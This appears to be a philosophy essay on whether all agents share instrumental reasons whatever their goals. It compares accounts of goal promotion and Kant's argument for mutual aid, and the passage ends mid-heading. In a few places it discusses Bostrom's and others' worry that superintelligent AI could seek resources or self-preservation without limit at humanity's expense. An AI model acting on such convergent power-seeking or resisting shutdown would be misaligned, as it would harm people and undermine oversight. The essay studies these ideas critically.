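# Reasons Every Agent Has Whatever Its Goals: A Test for Theories of Instrumental Rationality

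## What it means for every agent to have the same reason

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Nearly all philosophers count it as part of practical rationality, which is being reasonable in what one does and intends, and some think it is all of practical rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), the view that it is all of practical rationality threatens the authority of morality, because if acting morally serves none of a person's ends, she could refuse to do it without being irrational.

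An agent is anything that acts on goals, whether a person or a machine. A goal, or end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, though it need not be decisive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), a couple are deciding where to eat. The enormous onion rings at one restaurant are a reason to go there, and the difficulty of parking is a reason not to.

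### The puzzle and the magic button

An instrumental reason is a reason that an agent has because the act serves one of her goals. In an example from Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), someone caught in the rain has an instrumental reason to put up her umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or she wants to get wet. So it seems that we must know what people want before we can say anything about their instrumental reasons.

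In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which makes the thesis easier to accept than it sounds. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not mind any pain, however great, that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he could still plan flawlessly. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might soon make itself less intelligent. He claims only that the combinations are logically possible, not that such agents would be easy to build.

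Instrumental reasons depend on goals, and goals could be anything. Together, these two ideas seem to imply that we can say nothing informative about what all agents have instrumental reason to do.

Sharadin answers with the example of a magic button whose only effect is that whoever presses it immediately achieves one of her goals. If such a button existed, the sand-counter and the person who wants to get wet would both have an instrumental reason to press it, and we could know this without asking what their goals were.

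The discouraging argument fails because a quantity can depend on an input and still be the same for every input. Let R(G) be the set of acts that an agent with goal G has instrumental reason to do. The premises establish that R(G) depends on G and that G could be almost anything, but it does not follow that the sets R(G) have no member in common.

Sharadin warns that the claim about the button may not be strictly true on every way of formalising it. One difficulty is that an agent whose only goal is never to press a button could not achieve that goal by pressing one. The example refutes an inference, but because the button is fictional, it leaves open whether any real act or possession works in the same way. The usual candidates are all-purpose means such as money, skill and liberty, but unlike the button, these take effort to get and can turn out to be useless.

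### Convergent and categorical reasons

A convergent reason is an instrumental reason that all or almost all agents have, whatever their goals. Sharadin takes the word "convergent" from Bostrom with some hesitation, because philosophers have more often called such reasons "universal" or, more confusingly, "categorical".

The second label could be confused with a distinction that Immanuel Kant drew in 1785. A hypothetical imperative commands an act as a means to something the agent wills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If you intend to go to law school, take the admission test", which does not apply to anyone with no end that the test would serve. A categorical imperative, such as "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance", applies whether or not assistance serves any of the agent's ends, and on Kant's view she has a reason to comply either way. Philippa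 Foot pointed out that applying to someone regardless of her ends is separate from giving her a reason to comply. A rule of etiquette applies to people regardless of what they want, yet someone who does not care about etiquette may have no reason to follow it.

Convergent reasons are hypothetical in Kant's sense because they depend on a person's goals, even though very many different goals support them. If a person's goals were removed one at a time, a convergent reason would last until no goal supporting it remained, while a categorical reason would still be there after every goal was gone. The two kinds of reason also differ in their grounds. If the reason to save the drowning stranger is convergent, the rescuer has it because saving him serves something she herself wants.

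Moral philosophers have a particular interest in reasons of this kind because many of them are drawn to three claims that seem to conflict: that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of hers, that an act is wrong for a person only if she has a reason not to do it, and that some acts are wrong for everybody no matter what they desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conflict the Central Problem and illustrates it with Hitler, whose order of genocide was surely wrong even if not giving it would have served none of his desires. Most responses give up one of the three claims. But all three could be true if every possible set of desires supported a reason against the acts that are wrong for everybody, though that is a lot to assume.

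### Three theories of instrumental rationality

Whether there are convergent reasons depends partly on what instrumental rationality is. Philosophers and decision theorists use at least three accounts of it. These accounts address somewhat different questions, so a claim that is true on one may not even make sense on another.

Promotionalism is the view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of her goals. Sharadin reports that almost everyone accepts this view as an account of instrumental reasons. Some philosophers define promotion in terms of the probability of achieving the goal, and others in terms of how closely the world comes to fit it. Since promoting a single goal is enough, promotionalists have to recognise a great many reasons, which often conflict. For example, a person who wants to be dry and also wants her hands free has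 a reason to open her umbrella and a reason not to.

Means-end coherence is a requirement on combinations of attitudes. An agent violates it by intending an end without intending the means they believe necessary for it. John Broome's example is a man in a burning hotel. He intends to live and knows that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. The fault is that his intentions do not fit his beliefs, none of which is false.

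The requirement is narrower than it looks. An agent violates it only if she believes that she will not achieve her end unless she intends the means now. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly is not incoherent if she thinks she can go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and believes she cannot do it painlessly, need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. An agent can also be coherent when her beliefs are false. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin is coherent in intending to mix the petrol with tonic, though if reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for an incoherent agent to become coherent, which are intending the means, dropping the end and abandoning the belief. So the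 requirement may apply to all agents without there being any one act that all of them must intend.

Expected utility theory is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It represents how much an agent values each possible outcome by a number, its utility, and how likely she thinks each relevant event is by a probability. If an act *a* leads to outcome *x*ᵢ when event *E*ᵢ occurs, its expected utility is

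EU(*a*) = Σᵢ *p*(*E*ᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ),

and a rational agent chooses an act for which this sum is at least as great as for any alternative. The everyday example is a cook who wonders whether to crack one more egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. A fresh egg gives her a large omelette and a rotten one ruins it; if she leaves the egg alone she has a small omelette for certain. Say, for illustration, that the large omelette is worth 1 to her, the small one 0.8 and the ruined one 0. With a probability *p* that the egg is fresh, cracking it has an expected utility of *p* and leaving it has 0.8. She should crack it if she is more than 80 per cent confident that it is fresh.

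The formula doesn't restrict what the cook may value, since expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, as Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. It is still a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality is, and critics have challenged it over infinite values, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Promotionalists look for considerations in favour of an act, which other considerations may defeat, whereas the formula ranks whole options after everything has been added up.

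### How strong a claim of convergence can be

Writers on convergence are not always careful about how many goals they mean. Bostrom speaks of objectives useful for "almost any final goal" and then, in his official statement of the thesis a few lines later, of "a wide range of final goals". The second claim is weaker, because a wide range of goals can still be a tiny fraction of all possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects later formulations by other philosophers that vary in the same way.

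The claim that agents share a reason whatever their goals can mean at least three things: that the reason holds for every possible goal, for most possible goals, or for the goals humans typically have. A single odd goal refutes the first claim but not the other two. The claim about most goals requires some way of measuring shares of possible goals, because there are infinitely many of them. Tarsney proposes imagining an agent with randomly generated goals and asking whether it would more likely than not pursue the thing in question. The claim about most goals doesn't imply the claim about human goals, or vice versa. Human goals may be a small and unusual cluster among the possible ones, so something could serve nearly all of ours and few of the rest, or the reverse.

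An agent can have a reason to do something without having a decisive reason, one that outweighs all the reasons against it. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that something would help with a wide range of goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Sharadin suspects that the reasons that worry Bostrom, if they exist, are extremely weak, but he sets their weight aside to ask whether they exist.

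A reason might also hold in every situation or only in common ones. Bostrom claims only that the reasons he describes hold in "a wide range of situations", and he expects exceptions. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that more of them are not worth the effort, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may have nothing left to gather.

"Every agent has reason to seek resources" can mean any of twelve different claims, because there are three possible answers about goals, two about weight and two about circumstances. An argument for one of the weaker claims does not support the strongest one.

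### What an argument can assume while ignoring goals

An argument can require no assumptions about what agents want and still depend on many assumptions about what they are like and where they live. Kant argued that everyone has reason to want a world in which people sometimes help one another. On a common interpretation, which Sharadin follows, the argument applies to physically and cognitively limited agents, who will at some point need help whatever they are trying to do. It depends on these limits as much as on its indifference to goals. It would not apply to an agent that could do everything for itself, even if that agent had exactly the same goals as ours.

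Bostrom acknowledges that his own examples have conditions of this sort. Staying in existence usually helps an agent achieve its goals if they concern the future and the agent can do more for them by being around. A program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Intelligence and knowledge are useful to most agents, but an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

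Formal results need the same scrutiny. Tarsney complains that existing theorems about power-seeking make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces. One theorem assumes a world divided into separate regions, with fixed rules for how resources in one period produce resources in the next. A theorem like this may hold for a great many goals, yet we may learn little from it about agents in a different world.

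### Two readings and four questions

Sharadin sorts arguments for convergent reasons by whether we would welcome what they give agents reason to do. On the optimistic side he puts Kant on helping others, John Rawls on the "primary goods" that anyone would want whatever their idea of a good life, Christine Korsgaard on valuing one's own capacity to have goals, and Mark Schroeder on moral reasons that any desire would support. He also puts the epistemic instrumentalists there, who hold that believing what the evidence supports serves almost any goal. On the pessimistic side he puts Bostrom, who holds that almost any goal could give a superintelligent agent reason to acquire resources without limit, at humanity's expense. Both sides could be correct, since an agent can have a reason to cooperate and a reason to dominate, and classifying the arguments this way doesn't show which reason is weightier.

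We can sort these arguments better by asking four questions than by relying on their labels. How many goals does the argument cover? What else does it assume about the agent and its surroundings? How strong is the reason? Does the theory of instrumental rationality behind the argument explain why agents have that reason?

The magic button is an easy test case. Agents have a reason to press it whatever their goals, apart from a few contrived ones. The case assumes a good deal about an agent's surroundings, namely that the button is within reach and works for whoever presses it. It doesn't settle how strong the reason is, because the button might achieve only the presser's most trivial goal, and she might have something urgent to do elsewhere. Promotionalism readily explains the reason. Means-end coherence does not, unless the presser already intends the goal and believes she will achieve it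 only if she intends to press. Under expected utility theory, she should press only if nothing else she could do at that moment has a higher expected utility.

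## When an act promotes a goal

Promotionalists still have to explain what promoting a goal involves. In *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, Elson gives the example of Rhys, who wants to win a bicycle in a raffle. He is first in line, and the organisers will sell all 500 tickets. Buying every ticket would get him the bicycle, while buying 50 would give him one chance in ten. He seems to have some reason to buy 50 and more reason to buy 60, but promotionalism implies neither unless buying tickets that will probably lose can count as promoting his goal.

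The gap matters more when the claim is about every agent. To show that all agents have an instrumental reason to do something, a promotionalist must show that doing it promotes almost any goal. She can't check the goals one at a time, so she has to argue from an account of what promotion is. Sharadin adds that our intuitions about what promotes what are too weak to rely on when the stakes are high, as they are when we ask what very capable machines would have reason to do.

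Elson characterizes promotion by its connection to reasons. Promotionalists link having a reason to promoting a goal, and Elson adds that an agent has more reason for one act than for another if and only if the first would promote the goal to a greater degree. We can therefore test a definition of promotion by asking whether it gives people the reasons they seem to have. Most of the counterexamples below use this test.

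### Raising the probability of success

The raffle suggests that promoting a goal means making it more likely. If pr(G | *a*) is the probability that an agent achieves goal G given that she does *a*, then

*a* promotes G if and only if pr(G | *a*) > B,

where B is some baseline. More likely than what, though? DiPaolo and Behrends, in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, call this the Baseline Question.

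Mark Schroeder's answer is the probability of success if the agent does nothing:

pr(G | *a*) > pr(G | the agent does nothing).

Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* describes someone who wants $100 and has a .002 chance of getting it if she does nothing. Buying a ticket in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a $100 prize raises her chance to .01, so it promotes her goal.

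Daan Evers made two criticisms of this baseline. The first is that it is unclear what counts as doing nothing, since we could describe the same stillness as standing firm or being patient. Elson thinks a defender can accept this vagueness, because our reasons may be equally vague. The second, more serious criticism is that doing nothing can never promote anything, because no probability is greater than itself. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it if he does nothing more, but will lose it if he makes even a polite enquiry. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, yet on Schroeder's definition it does not promote his goal of getting it. Elson uses the term "sticky baseline" for the general difficulty that an act never counts as promotion if it only reaches the baseline, however high the baseline is.

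Schroeder's definition can be partly rescued if there are reasons against acts as well as for them. Doing anything lowers Artie's chances, so he has a reason against every alternative to doing nothing. He therefore has most reason to do nothing, although he has no reason for it. Elson finds this tolerable as an account of how people use the word "promote" but not as a theory of reasons.

Stephen Finlay compares the act with its omission:

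pr(G | *a*) > pr(G | the agent does not do *a*).

Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, answered with the case of Debbie, who has three buttons in front of her. Button A and button B each guarantee that she gets what she wants, and button C guarantees that she doesn't. She presses A. Had she not pressed it, she would certainly have pressed B. So

pr(G | not A) = pr(B | not A) × pr(G | B) + pr(C | not A) × pr(G | C) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

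Her chance of success is 1 whether or not she presses A, so Finlay's definition implies that pressing A does not promote her goal. A promotionalist who accepts this definition must conclude that her goal gives her no reason to press A, even though pressing A achieves the goal.

Some philosophers accept the verdict. Fischer, in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, defends probabilistic accounts against cases of this kind, and he and Eden Lin both hold that if a desire is certain to be satisfied whatever an agent does, nothing she does promotes it. They have to reject what Lin calls the Sufficiency Principle, that causing an outcome is enough for promoting it. According to the blog post *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015), Lin attributes this principle to many, perhaps most, of the philosophers who write about promotion. Elson casts doubt on it with a case in which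 someone shoots Smith, who would otherwise die of old age before the end of the century. The shot kills him, but it is odd to say that it promotes the outcome that Smith is dead by the century's end, which was going to happen anyway. Debbie's case is harder to dismiss in this way, because her success is certain only given her own inclinations, and she could press C even though she wouldn't.

### The probability just before the act

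Lin's own proposal is that an act promotes a goal when it makes the goal more likely than it was before. If pr₁ gives the probabilities just before the act and pr₂ those just after it, then *a* promotes G if and only if *a* causes it to be the case that

pr₂(G) > pr₁(G).

On this view, Debbie's story leaves out whether there was any chance that she would press C. If there was, her success was not yet certain, and pressing A promoted it. If there wasn't, pressing A promoted nothing. Lin thinks both verdicts are correct.

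Sharadin objects with a case in which Artie, who got the job, now wants tenure and is choosing between three plans. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly. The figures are as follows.

| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure given the plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | .88 | .95 | .836 |
| Publish sporadically | .10 | .75 | .075 |
| Never publish | .02 | .001 | .00002 |

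The products add up to about .911, which is Artie's chance of tenure before he has chosen. Publishing regularly would raise that chance to .95, so it promotes his goal. Publishing sporadically would lower it to .75, so by Lin's test it works against his goal. But if he never published, his chance would be only .001. He has more reason to publish regularly, but it is hard to believe that his goal gives him no reason to publish sporadically.

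The problem comes from the first column of figures. Suppose Artie were lazy, with a .88 probability of never publishing and only a .02 probability of publishing regularly. His prior chance of tenure would be about .095. Sporadic publication would still give him a .75 chance, so it would now greatly promote his goal, even though neither the tenure committee nor the effect of any plan has changed. Sharadin and Dellsén made the same objection earlier using a marathon runner, whose chance of finishing drops from about .856 to .2 if he trains sporadically. I think the tenure case is more persuasive because the sporadic plan there is a good one.

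Elson calls accounts like Finlay's and Lin's disposition-sensitive, because they make what an act promotes depend partly on what the agent was inclined to do. He points out that on Lin's account, an agent who is certain to do something has no reason to do it, since the prior probability already takes her doing it into account and the act cannot raise that probability. We then couldn't explain why she is certain to do it by saying that she always does what she has reason to do. Lin is aware of such cases but doubts that anyone is ever certain to do something in this way. He suggests that the account's other awkward verdicts may be worth accepting if a convincing theory of reasons can be built on it.

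Behrends and DiPaolo concluded in *Probabilistic promotion revisited* that nobody had yet given a satisfactory probabilistic account of promotion and that anyone who tried would face significant hurdles.

### Promotion as a comparison between acts

Sharadin and Dellsén give up the search for one baseline and make promotion contrastive, which means that an act promotes a goal only as compared with some other act. In terms of probability,

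doing *a* rather than *b* promotes G if and only if pr(G | *a*) > pr(G | *b*).

Pressing A rather than C promotes Debbie's goal, but pressing A rather than B does not. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal when the alternative is never publishing, but not when it is publishing regularly. Doing nothing rather than pestering Princeton promotes his getting the job. The calculation no longer includes the probability that he will adopt each plan, so his conscientiousness does not affect the result.

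We say that buying a ticket promotes winning, without mentioning an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as shorthand in which the alternative is clear from the conversation, usually that of not buying a ticket. Elson finds this unsatisfying because it seems plain that Debbie promotes her goal by pressing A, whatever anyone has been talking about.

If promotion is contrastive and instrumental reasons depend on promotion, the reasons must be contrastive too. A goal gives an agent a reason to do *a* rather than *b*, never a reason simply to do *a*. Sharadin shows what can go wrong when we leave out *b*. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but if we drop the comparison, we wrongly conclude that he has a reason to eat people, almost whatever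 he wants. The contrastive reason should worry other people only if Brett is likely to face that choice and has nothing better to eat.

So a claim of convergence is incomplete until it specifies the alternative the act is compared with. The same act may serve nearly every goal better than one alternative would, but hardly any goal better than another would. Sharadin later uses this point against Bostrom.

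Contrastivists disagree about how many alternatives an act must beat. Justin Snedegar, whose theory of contrastive reasons Sharadin and Dellsén take as their model, holds that an agent has a reason for an act, out of a set of options, only if the act promotes some goal better than every other option in the set. Elson objects that Rhys would then have no reason to buy 499 tickets when he could buy 500. He thinks this view confuses what one has some reason to do with what one ought to do. The pairwise definition avoids the objection because buying 499 tickets rather than 498 promotes winning.

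### Fit, and goals that nobody can achieve

If promoting a goal means making it more likely, nobody can promote an impossible goal, because its probability is always zero. One such goal is to achieve none of one's goals, since achieving it would mean achieving a goal. Suppose someone offers a woman with this goal a pill that will frustrate a large share of her other desires. Yet Sharadin and Dellsén think she has a reason to take it, because it would bring her closer to what she wants.

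Being closer here means that the world better matches the content of the goal. Sharadin sets this out with an ordering of possible worlds. Write *w*₁ ≿ *w*₂ if world *w*₁ fits goal G at least as well as *w*₂ does, and *w*₁ ≻ *w*₂ if, in addition, *w*₂ does not fit it as well as *w*₁. Then

*a* promotes G if and only if *w*ₐ ≻ *w*@,

where *w*ₐ is the world in which the agent does *a* and *w*@ is the actual world before she acts. An agent who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes her goal with each grain she counts, even if she has no chance of finishing.

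Fit alone gives the wrong answer about lotteries. Someone who wants $100 and spends a dollar on a ticket will most likely end up a dollar further from it. If an act promoted a goal whenever it improved either the fit or the probability, some foolish trades would count as promoting a goal. In Sharadin and Dellsén's counterexample, Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. Swapping them all for one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery would count, because it raises her chance of having 100 bars from zero to 1 per cent. If she instead held 49 of the tickets and no chocolate, swapping them all for a single bar would also count, because it improves the fit.

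Their solution is to average the fit over the possible outcomes, in the way that expected utility averages value:

EF(*a*, G) = Σᵢ pr(*o*ᵢ | *a*) × F(*o*ᵢ, G).

F measures how well outcome *o*ᵢ fits the goal, from 0 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Doing *a* rather than *b* promotes G if and only if EF(*a*, G) is greater than EF(*b*, G), and the size of the difference is a natural measure of how much it promotes G. If fit is the share of the 100 bars that Annie has, the expected fit is .49 for refusing either trade and .01 for accepting it.

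This matters only if people can promote impossible goals, which several philosophers deny. DiPaolo and Behrends suggest that the woman's reason to take the pill comes from a related desire, such as the desire to have as few of her desires satisfied as possible. Lin adds that if she had no such desire, and the pill were even mildly unpleasant, she would have more reason to refuse it than to take it. He infers that the impossible goal gives her no reason to take it. Sharadin and Dellsén don't share his intuition, and they reply that the inference fails anyway, because a reason that is always outweighed may still exist. They also consider two pills, one of which frustrates one more desire than the other. They find it bewildering that she should have no more reason to take the stronger pill, while Elson finds this entirely natural.

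He tries to settle the dispute with cases in which a neighbouring desire is unlikely. A driver in Montreal badly wants to end a long road trip by watching the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has run out of fuel and he has only enough to reach Saskatchewan. He has no reason to drive there, though a world in which he gets halfway seems to fit his goal better than one in which he stays at home. Similarly, someone who longs to visit another star has no reason to take the lift to the top floor, though at the right moment it would bring her slightly nearer to one. These cases seem to me to count against fit. Its defenders could refine the notion to give no credit for half a journey, but they would then have to explain why it matters if half of one's desires are frustrated.

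### The lowest possible baseline

Elson returns to probability and sets the baseline as low as it will go:

*a* promotes G if and only if the agent is able to do some *b* such that pr(G | *a*) > pr(G | *b*).

On Elson's view, an act promotes an agent's goal if it makes the goal more likely than something else she is able to do would. Sporadic publication promotes Artie's goal because he could decide never to publish, however unlikely he is to do so. Likewise, pressing A promotes Debbie's goal because she is able to press C. If C were locked in a glass case, every option left to her would guarantee success, and nothing she did would promote her goal. Elson agrees with Lin and Fischer that an agent cannot promote what will happen whatever she does, but he compares each act with everything she is able to do, including things she is certain not to do.

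A drawback of Elson's definition is that it gives agents a large number of reasons. Elson imagines having $10,000 and wanting $20,000 in ten years. The chance of success is .7 if he invests the money, .3 if he puts it in a savings account, .1 if he does nothing, .05 if he gives half of it to charity and .01 if he gives it all away. By his definition, wanting to double his money gives him a reason to give half of it away.

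He accepts this, and argues that such reasons are real but seldom worth mentioning. Suppose that a man who wants to double his money also wants, above all, to give something to his old college, and does not care how much. Giving half his money and giving all of it serve that goal equally well. He should clearly give half, because that leaves him a better chance of doubling his money.

Snedegar raises a more technical worry. He holds that a single goal cannot make the same fact both a reason for an act and a reason against it. On Elson's view it can, because any act in the middle of the ranking is better than one alternative and worse than another. Elson replies with the example of someone looking for strong coffee. The fact that there is fairly strong coffee in the study is a reason to go there, given that the bathroom has weak coffee, and a reason not to, given that the kitchen has espresso.

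The reply relies on comparisons, and the two formulas are closely related. An act promotes a goal in Elson's sense exactly when it promotes the goal in the contrastive probabilistic sense compared with at least one available alternative. Elson's definition lets us leave that alternative unnamed. If poison is among the things Brett could eat, then on this definition he has a reason, without qualification, to eat people. Convergent reasons are therefore easy to find, and we learn little about what agents will do by finding one unless we also know how weighty it is.

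### The magic button again

Suppose pressing the magic button is certain to achieve some goal G. On Schroeder's definition, the agent has a reason to press it unless she would be certain to achieve G by doing nothing. On Finlay's definition, whether she has a reason depends on what she would do if she didn't press it. Suppose a second button also achieves G, and she would certainly press that one if she didn't press the first. Then, on Finlay's definition, she has no reason to press the first.

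The strangest result comes from Lin's definition, which implies that an agent who was certain to press the button has no reason to press it, because she was already certain to achieve G. On this definition, if every agent were perfectly disposed to press magic buttons, no agent would have a reason to press one.

For a contrastive probabilist, the agent has a reason to press the button rather than walk away if walking away would leave G less than certain. She has no reason to press it rather than the second button. Elson's definition gives her a non-contrastive reason to press it if she could do something else that would make G less likely. It also gives her a reason to toss a coin and press the button only if it lands heads, since that makes G more likely than walking away would.

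The expected-fit account differs from the probabilistic accounts when an agent wants to achieve nothing but also wants a biscuit, which she can get by pressing the button. On the probabilistic accounts, her goal of achieving nothing gives her no reason either way, because the probability of achieving it is zero whatever she does. On the expected-fit account, that goal gives her a reason to leave the button alone rather than press it, because satisfying one more desire would take her further from achieving nothing.

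## Means that serve almost any goal: Kant on helping others and Rawls on primary goods

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant discusses imperatives of skill, which concern how to achieve an end and not whether the end is any good. He says a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions. In the same discussion, he remarks that parents have their children learn many things because they don't know what the children will later want to do. Reading and arithmetic, for example, would be useful in most of the lives a child might choose.

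Kant thought that parents overdid this and commonly neglected to teach their children which ends are worth having. But he relies on a similar thought when he discusses a man who would rather enjoy himself than cultivate his talent. Kant argues that the man cannot will that everyone live this way, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, which are useful for "all kinds of possible aims".

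The claim that an agent has reason to develop all its talents is too strong. Learning to read rather than learning nothing makes success more likely for almost any future goal, but learning the violin rather than learning to read does not. Uncertainty about one's future ends is a reason to acquire widely useful skills, and a limited agent has to leave some talents undeveloped to do so.

### A world in which nobody helps

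Kant's argument for helping others starts with a man whose life is going well and who sees other people struggling. He won't rob or even envy them, but he doesn't want to help them either. Kant concedes that the human race could survive if everyone were like this. It might even do better than it does now, when people chatter about sympathy and cheat each other when they can. But Kant says nobody can will that such indifference be a law of nature, because the man may one day need other people's love and sympathy, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting them.

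On the instrumental reading that Sharadin follows, the argument begins from a convergent reason. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. Agents with limited powers will sometimes need help to achieve their ends, whatever those ends are.
2. An agent who wills an end has reason to will the means that it requires.
3. So every limited agent has reason to want a world in which people sometimes help one another.
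4. If indifference were a law of nature, nobody would help anyone.
5. So no limited agent can consistently will that indifference should be a law of nature.
6. It is wrong to act on a principle that one cannot will as a law for everyone.
7. So it is wrong for a limited agent to adopt indifference as her principle.

The second premise is close to means-end coherence. The sixth is a version of Kant's categorical imperative, not a claim about means and ends, so instrumental rationality can support the argument only through the fifth step at most.

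Kant warns that an imperative that seems categorical may be a hypothetical one in disguise. "Don't make lying promises" would be mere advice if it meant only that people stop trusting liars when they find them out. "Help others" would likewise be mere advice if it meant only that others might not help you if you don't help them.

### Agents who can do without help

The argument does not cover agents who never need anyone's help, yet Kant insists that moral laws hold for every rational being and do not depend on peculiarities of human nature.

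Barbara Herman tried to reconcile these claims in an article on mutual aid first published in 1984. According to the blog post *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), she holds that the categorical imperative applies to all rational beings but doesn't give them all the same duties. On her view, rational beings who did not depend on one another would have no duty to help. The post describes this as surprising, but we should expect it on the instrumental reading.

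A defender of the argument could reply that even a very powerful agent might need help some day, since few agents are self-sufficient in every possible circumstance. Kant says only that such a need could sometimes arise. For a promotionalist, however, the strength of the reason to want help presumably depends on how likely the need is, and for a sufficiently capable agent that reason might be negligible.

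A second way to escape is to want less. Herman imagines a Stoic willing to give up any end that he could achieve only with someone else's help. Kant seems to allow this, since he says that we can always be rid of a hypothetical imperative by giving up the aim. Herman replies that the Stoic would have to rank his independence above everything else he cares about, and that he can't control whether he falls into serious trouble. He might even need help to resist a temptation to abandon his Stoicism. As *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* observes, this reply is not conclusive, since a Stoic who is lucky or willing to fail has no need to change his mind.

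Herman's more important reply is that no human being can give up certain ends, which she connects with what Kant calls true needs. We can pursue our ends using our own powers, things, or the services of other people. Because our own powers are limited, we cannot do without other people's services altogether. This answers the Stoic if he is human, but the argument now depends on ends that all dependent beings share, so it is no longer independent of what agents want.

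Kant may have intended something like this. He says that we can safely attribute one end, happiness, to all dependent rational beings. According to an editor's note in the English edition of his *Groundwork*, he can derive the duty of beneficence from universal law in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* only because everyone pursues happiness and so wants other people's voluntary help. If that is right, Kant's case for beneficence starts from a goal that everyone supposedly has, whereas the magic button would be useful even to agents with no goal in common.

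### From wanting help to giving it

Someone can have a reason to want help without having a reason to give it. A woman who wants to live among helpful people has a reason to praise generosity and perhaps to vote for laws that require bystanders to rescue people. But it may suit her best if everyone else is helpful and she keeps her time and money for herself. Kant recognises this temptation. He says that when we do wrong, we want the opposite of our own principle to remain a law, but take the liberty of making an exception for ourselves.

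The thought experiment makes this gap hard to see. Kant says that a rational person who wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his control. In the thought experiment, the indifferent man controls whether other people help, because his principle becomes a law of nature. In reality, most people remain just as helpful after he refuses to help one stranger, so he can refuse without failing to will any means his ends require.

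Sometimes, of course, helping people makes them more likely to help in return. Say that helping costs the agent *c*, that receiving help later would be worth *h* to her, and that helping now raises her chance of receiving it by *q*. If she cares about nothing else, helping has the higher expected utility if and only if

*q* × *h* > *c*.

If *h* is fifty times *c*, helping has to raise her chance of being helped by more than 2 percentage points. It might easily do that in a village where everybody remembers who helped with the harvest, but probably not when she is changing trains in a foreign city and a stranger needs help with a suitcase. A promotionalist can say that she has some reason to help in both places, provided *q* is above zero, but in the city she may have more reason to catch her train.

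Schopenhauer and Sidgwick both took Kant's argument to be prudential in roughly this way. Herman rejects this reading, though she doesn't consider it a crude misunderstanding. *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* explains that the prudential reading makes beneficence a kind of insurance, so how much people should help others depends on their own risks and how willing they are to take them. Rich and healthy people, who are often best placed to help, might sensibly decide not to. The post questions whether Herman's own argument escapes the problem, since she too appeals to what we need from other people. A rich woman might give away much of her money and later be unable to afford an expensive medical treatment. Herman answers that the duty concerns what our agency requires in general and need not protect us against every contingency.

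Rawls reads the example differently in his lectures on the history of moral philosophy. He asks what a person could will if she set aside her own particular characteristics and ends and did not know what place she would have in the resulting world. Someone who might turn out to be either the helper or the person in need cannot make an exception for herself. Herman objects that this only makes everyone cautious about risk, so the argument is prudential after all. Even if Herman is wrong, the argument now relies on the person's ignorance to get from wanting help to giving it, and instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to ignore what she knows about herself.

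Other readers think the fault is a kind of inconsistency. In *Consistency in action* (2012), Onora O'Neill criticises universality tests, including many versions of the Golden Rule, that make what is morally acceptable depend on what people want. She takes Kant to be testing whether a person's intentions would be consistent if everyone acted on her principle. Wilson similarly takes Kant to be arguing from logic that it would be inconsistent for all members of a society to want help when they need it and refuse to give it. That may be so, but one person who wants help and refuses to give it need not have inconsistent intentions. The inconsistency appears when we suppose that she wills her principle for everyone, and an instrumental argument can't supply that step. Christine Korsgaard, who also draws on Kant, looks for it in what agents must value to have goals at all.

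Even if the whole argument succeeds, it leaves open how much help a person should give. Herman takes the duty to be a general policy of treating other people's true needs as claims on us, though competing claims can sometimes defeat them. Other people want more than anyone could provide, and some of their wants conflict, so beneficence has to be selective, as O'Neill says in *Kantians and Famine Relief*.

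### Choosing without knowing one's ends

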